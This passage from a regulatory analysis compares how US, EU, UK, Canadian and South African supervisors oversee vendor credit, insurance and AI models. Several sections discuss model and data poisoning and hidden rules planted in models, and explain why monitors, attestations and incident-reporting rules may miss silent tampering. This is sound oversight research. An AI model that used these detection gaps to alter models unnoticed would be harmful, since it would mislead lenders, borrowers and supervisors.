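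The guidance is also not binding. It says that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says only that non-compliance "alone" will not. According to a footnote in the guidance, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds that a bank never tested its vendor's model therefore could not rely on the guidance alone and would have to show that the lack of testing was unsafe.

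The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. Most US banks are smaller than that, but the guidance may also be relevant to those with significant exposure to model risk. That could well include a small bank that makes most of its loans through a vendor's model.

The agencies cite supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as their reasons. They also argue that a practice that works at one bank may not work at another. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require yearly validation, which suggests that some banks had been treating the guidance as rules. The 2026 bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

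There is a good case for flexible guidance, since a 20-variable scorecard doesn't need the same checks as a model with thousands of variables. But when guidance is non-binding, a bank has less leverage to get notice of model changes from a reluctant vendor, because it can't say that its supervisor requires it.

The guidance leaves a larger gap by excluding generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions, such as releasing a payment, as well as produce answers). The agencies left them out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a vendor uses a language model to read payslips and a statistical model to turn the figures into a score, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model that supplies its income figures. The guidance's definition of a model also excludes software that only follows fixed rules, so Michigan's MiDAS would not have counted as one.

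The guidance does say that a bank's wider risk management should cover the systems that the guidance excludes. In April the agencies also planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The FDIC has published a separate request about how it examines banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, one of its questions is how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of technology from controlled experiments.

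### What bank examiners ask about vendors

Bank examiners began asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. People familiar with the examinations told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending. Examiners also asked how banks check vendors and their subcontractors, who has authority to shut a system down, and whether the bank could leave a vendor after a safety breach. The sources said examiners were gathering information and not yet restricting particular uses.

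On November 4, 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners on generative and agentic AI. Its title comes from the term US federal agencies now use for artificial intelligence. The framework covers 16 topics, from data governance to internal audit. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026).

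The framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting is in the next, "high". One factor is whether the bank can trace an answer to a rationale good enough for its legal duties, including adverse action notices. A language model that refuses the invented applicant without giving usable reasons would do badly on that factor.

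The OCC's framework goes further on vendors than the April guidance. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists points for examiners to consider, including the provider's access to the bank's systems and data, changes to the model or service, notice of incidents, and contractual responsibility. The list also covers "fourth parties", such as a language-model company whose product is inside the vendor's software. The bank remains accountable even if it has no contract with that company.

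The OCC's framework also lists data and model poisoning, both forms of tampering, among its cybersecurity threats, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Another passage could matter more in practice. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that a bank may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. If somebody had added a hidden rule that releases every payment to one merchant, the bank could treat the rule as a control failure without proving that any payment was fraudulent.

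But the framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown points out that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and the OCC says it does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. An examiner who uses it well might find that a bank has no way of learning about a vendor's changes, but she would need to look at the vendor's systems to find out that someone had altered the model's weights.

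The Bank Service Company Act lets federal bank supervisors examine a service that a vendor performs for a bank much as if the bank performed it itself. Examiners could use this power to inspect logs and model files that the bank has no right to see, but they examine only some vendors. The supervisor of federal credit unions has long lacked an equivalent power, which matters for platforms like Upstart that serve credit unions as well as banks.

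A vendor also has to alert its bank customers to a computer-security incident that is likely to materially disrupt or degrade its service for four hours or more. If an intruder alters a model without slowing it down, the service will look normal to anyone who measures it by response times. The vendor might therefore not notice the incident or report it.

State supervisors have their own AI exam framework, which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released on September 16. It covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank lenders, according to *Key Themes In State Bank Supervisors' AI Exam Framework* (Goodman, Banks and Dugas, 2026).

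### A lighter approach to banks' suppliers

Examiners are asking more about AI, but the federal agencies have proposed relaxing their general guidance on suppliers. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes a draft that would replace the 2023 version. The agencies say that banks often read the 2023 guidance as a list of requirements, applied heightened oversight to every supplier regardless of risk, and felt discouraged from using newer companies. The comment period closed on November 16, 2026. Like the model-risk guidance, the new guidance would not be enforceable.

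Under the draft, banks should match their checks to the risk of each supplier, but they may accept some remaining risk if reducing it is impractical or if they have few alternatives. This is realistic, because a small bank can't force a large vendor to open its systems. But banks have the fewest alternatives when one vendor dominates the market, so they could end up accepting the most risk from the vendor whose failure would affect the most borrowers.

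### US insurers: a registry for vendors

US states regulate insurance, and their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). A draft dated July 8, 2026, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), would bring regulators into direct contact with vendors. It works as follows:

1. A vendor registers voluntarily with the NAIC, describes its ownership and governance, and lists the insurers that buy its data or models.
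2. By registering, it commits to answer regulators' questions within set times. They can ask for validation results, change logs and audit trails.
3. Every year, a senior leader with relevant technical expertise attests that the governance programme works and that the vendor's data and models comply with the law in each state where insurers use them.
4. The vendor reports material changes to the registry, including the retirement of a model. Regulators can then ask for documents if a change seems likely to affect consumers or alter the model's behaviour significantly.

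If an insurer uses a model from a vendor that stays out of the registry, either the insurer or the vendor must file the model when a regulator asks. If the vendor withholds information, the regulator may prohibit insurers from using the model in that state. The threat could be effective, because the vendor would lose its customers there. But the insurers would also have to replace the model, and under the draft they remain fully responsible for complying with the law in the meantime.

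Confidentiality rules could leave regulators in some states with less vendor information than those in others. The NAIC is not subject to open-records laws, but the states are. The NAIC would share information that a vendor marks as confidential only with states that have the authority to protect it, and some states may need to pass new laws before they can receive it.

The draft covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes car and home insurance. The repair-firm scheme concerns claims, so it would fall outside the draft even if every vendor registered. The NAIC describes the draft as the first phase of a broader framework.

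Even for a pricing model, the registry would be better at exposing poor governance than tampering. An intruder won't report a change to the registry, and an executive can honestly attest to a model without knowing that someone has altered it. If a vendor secretly lowered one client's risk estimates, the attestation would come from the same vendor that made the change.

The registry might be more useful after someone finds a fault. It would list each vendor's customers, so a regulator could warn all of them on the same day. Lenders learnt of Equifax's error about two months after it began. A regulator could also compare a vendor's change log with the dates on which several insurers' scores shifted. If scores shifted at all of them and the log doesn't explain it, the regulator would have good reason to inspect the vendor.

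### The questions for insurers

The NAIC has also drafted an AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of optional questions that state examiners can ask insurers. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) explains the latest draft, which, unlike the vendor framework, is not limited to pricing and underwriting. When an insurer uses a third-party model, an examiner may ask how the insurer gets enough evidence to monitor the risk and how it learns of material changes or incidents. An insurer without a good answer has a problem with its contract, even if nothing is wrong with the model.

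The draft also sets out what makes human review meaningful. Examiners consider whether reviewers have the authority to reverse decisions, whether they do so in practice, and whether reversals are recorded. They also consider whether reviewers have the experience to judge the tool's performance. Finally, they assess whether the process is designed to support effective review, using measures such as how often reviewers override the model.

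The plaintiffs suing over nH Predict allege that UnitedHealthcare managers disciplined staff whose decisions strayed too far from the tool's predictions. If that is true, UnitedHealthcare's process didn't give staff enough authority to overrule the tool. Override rates are harder to interpret. Suppose a claims model is wrong about 5% of claims and reviewers override it on 0.2%. Even if every override is right, they correct only 4% of its errors. But an examiner can calculate this only if somebody has independently measured the 5% error rate. Without that measurement, a low override rate could also mean that the model is very good.

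More than 20 organisations, including the main trade associations, commented on the previous draft. One objection was to covering generalised linear models, which include the logistic regressions used in scorecards. Insurers argued that regulators already review simple, fixed models when insurers file their rates. The new draft lets an examiner leave such models out altogether, but does not require it.

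Excusing fixed, transparent models from further questions seems reasonable for technical failures, but for tampering it assumes that the model in use is the one that was filed. Models of this kind are the easiest to check, so before excusing one, an examiner could recalculate a few scores from the filed formula with little effort.

Industry groups also opposed a question about testing for proxy relationships, in which a neutral variable such as a postcode stands in for a protected trait, and the drafters removed it. The drafters did not accept a request to count a consumer impact as adverse only if it breaks regulatory standards, so a lawful premium increase might still count as adverse. They also rejected some commenters' proposal for formal rules of evidence, and left examiners to follow the NAIC's existing handbooks when deciding whether to corroborate what an insurer tells them.

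An insurer deceived by its vendor about tampering will repeat the vendor's false account in good faith. An examiner who asks the insurer for documents may receive only more of the vendor's, and so would need records the vendor did not write, such as the insurer's own logs.

The drafters planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's meeting in Texas on November 14–17, 2026. It is unclear whether it was adopted, because Legal 500's November 18 article still describes the vote as only planned. It is also unclear whether anything was decided there about the vendor framework. Meanwhile, the NAIC is widening a pilot programme for evaluating insurers' AI, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

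### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on the companies that develop AI systems, which it calls providers. Its strictest ordinary rules apply to "high-risk" uses, which include evaluating individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Lawmakers postponed the rules for these uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027.

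The high-risk categories leave out many uses of vendor models in finance, including car and home insurance and lending to companies. The creditworthiness category expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. This spares banks extra paperwork for systems that protect their customers, but a fraud model can also harm an honest customer, for example by blocking her card while she is abroad. The repair firm's claims model would not be high-risk under these categories.

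For a credit model, the provider must manage risks, document the system, design it to keep logs, and make it suitably accurate and secure. Security includes preventing and detecting attempts to poison the training data or the model, so the act deals with tampering more directly than the US guidance does. But providers of credit and insurance systems assess their own compliance, and no outside auditor has to confirm it before the system goes on sale.

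Authorities can demand the documentation and training data. They can also obtain the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the other material have proved insufficient. This access is close to what Casper and colleagues recommend, but an authority must first have a reason to look. For banks and insurers, the authority is normally their financial supervisor.

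A provider must report a serious incident, generally within 15 days of learning of it. It doesn't have to report every update, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The buyer's duties include monitoring the system and keeping the logs under its control for at least six months. A lender should keep logs longer, since a default may take a year to appear.

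### Critical suppliers in the EU and the UK

Other European rules address the risk of many firms depending on one supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and to secure rights of access and audit when a supplier supports a critical function. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical and then inspect it directly. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, they can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

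The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 names, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and several telecoms, data and consulting companies. None of them mainly develops AI models. A specialist vendor of credit scores may be too small for the list, even if it makes thousands of decisions a day for a few lenders.

The UK has had similar rules since January 2025. Regulators can demand information from a supplier, commission expert reviews, and censure the supplier or restrict its services, but only after the Treasury has designated it as critical. In January 2026, a committee of MPs complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

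Both regimes focus on keeping services running. An inspector would ask how soon the supplier could recover from an outage, and might find weak access controls while checking this. DORA's definition of an incident also covers damage to data integrity, so a bank that discovered an altered model might have to report it. But the regime relies on someone other than the inspector to discover the alteration.

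### Canada and South Africa

In Canada, a single guideline for banks and insurers, Guideline E-23 from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on May 1, 2027. It covers models that use AI and machine learning and, unlike the US guidance, does not exclude generative AI. An institution must include vendor models in its inventory, rate their risk, have them reviewed independently and monitor them.

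A Canadian lender would therefore have to consider the language model that reads payslips as well as the scorecard that uses its output. The guideline places duties on the institution but gives it no new right to inspect the vendor's model. An independent reviewer might detect an altered model by comparing the live service with the approved version, but a reviewer who received only the vendor's documents would be checking only governance.

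South Africa is at an earlier stage. The Financial Sector Conduct Authority, the Prudential Authority and the South African Reserve Bank published a discussion paper on December 1, 2026, according to Head Topics' *SA Regulators Probe AI Vendor Concentration Risks in Finance*, which summarises a report by the news site TechCentral. The paper creates no duties yet, and the authorities are accepting comments until February 26, 2027.

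The paper draws on a 2024 survey of about 2,080 financial institutions. Of those that used AI, only 30% had board-level oversight of it, and 45% had no framework for governing their data. Most AI users outside the largest banks depended entirely on vendors for important functions. The authorities suggest that smaller institutions might need tougher governance duties because they can't see how their models behave internally. The US takes the opposite approach and expects less of smaller banks. Tougher duties could protect customers better, but they wouldn't by themselves give a small insurer access to a vendor's logs.

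The authorities also raise the idea of designating some AI providers "systemically important" and supervising them more closely. They cite the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted banks and payment services in several countries. That failure was obvious within hours because computers stopped working. If somebody altered a credit model that many lenders share, the computers would keep working and each lender would see only its own applicants. A supervisor could send the same reference cases through several lenders and compare the scores, which no lender could easily arrange alone.
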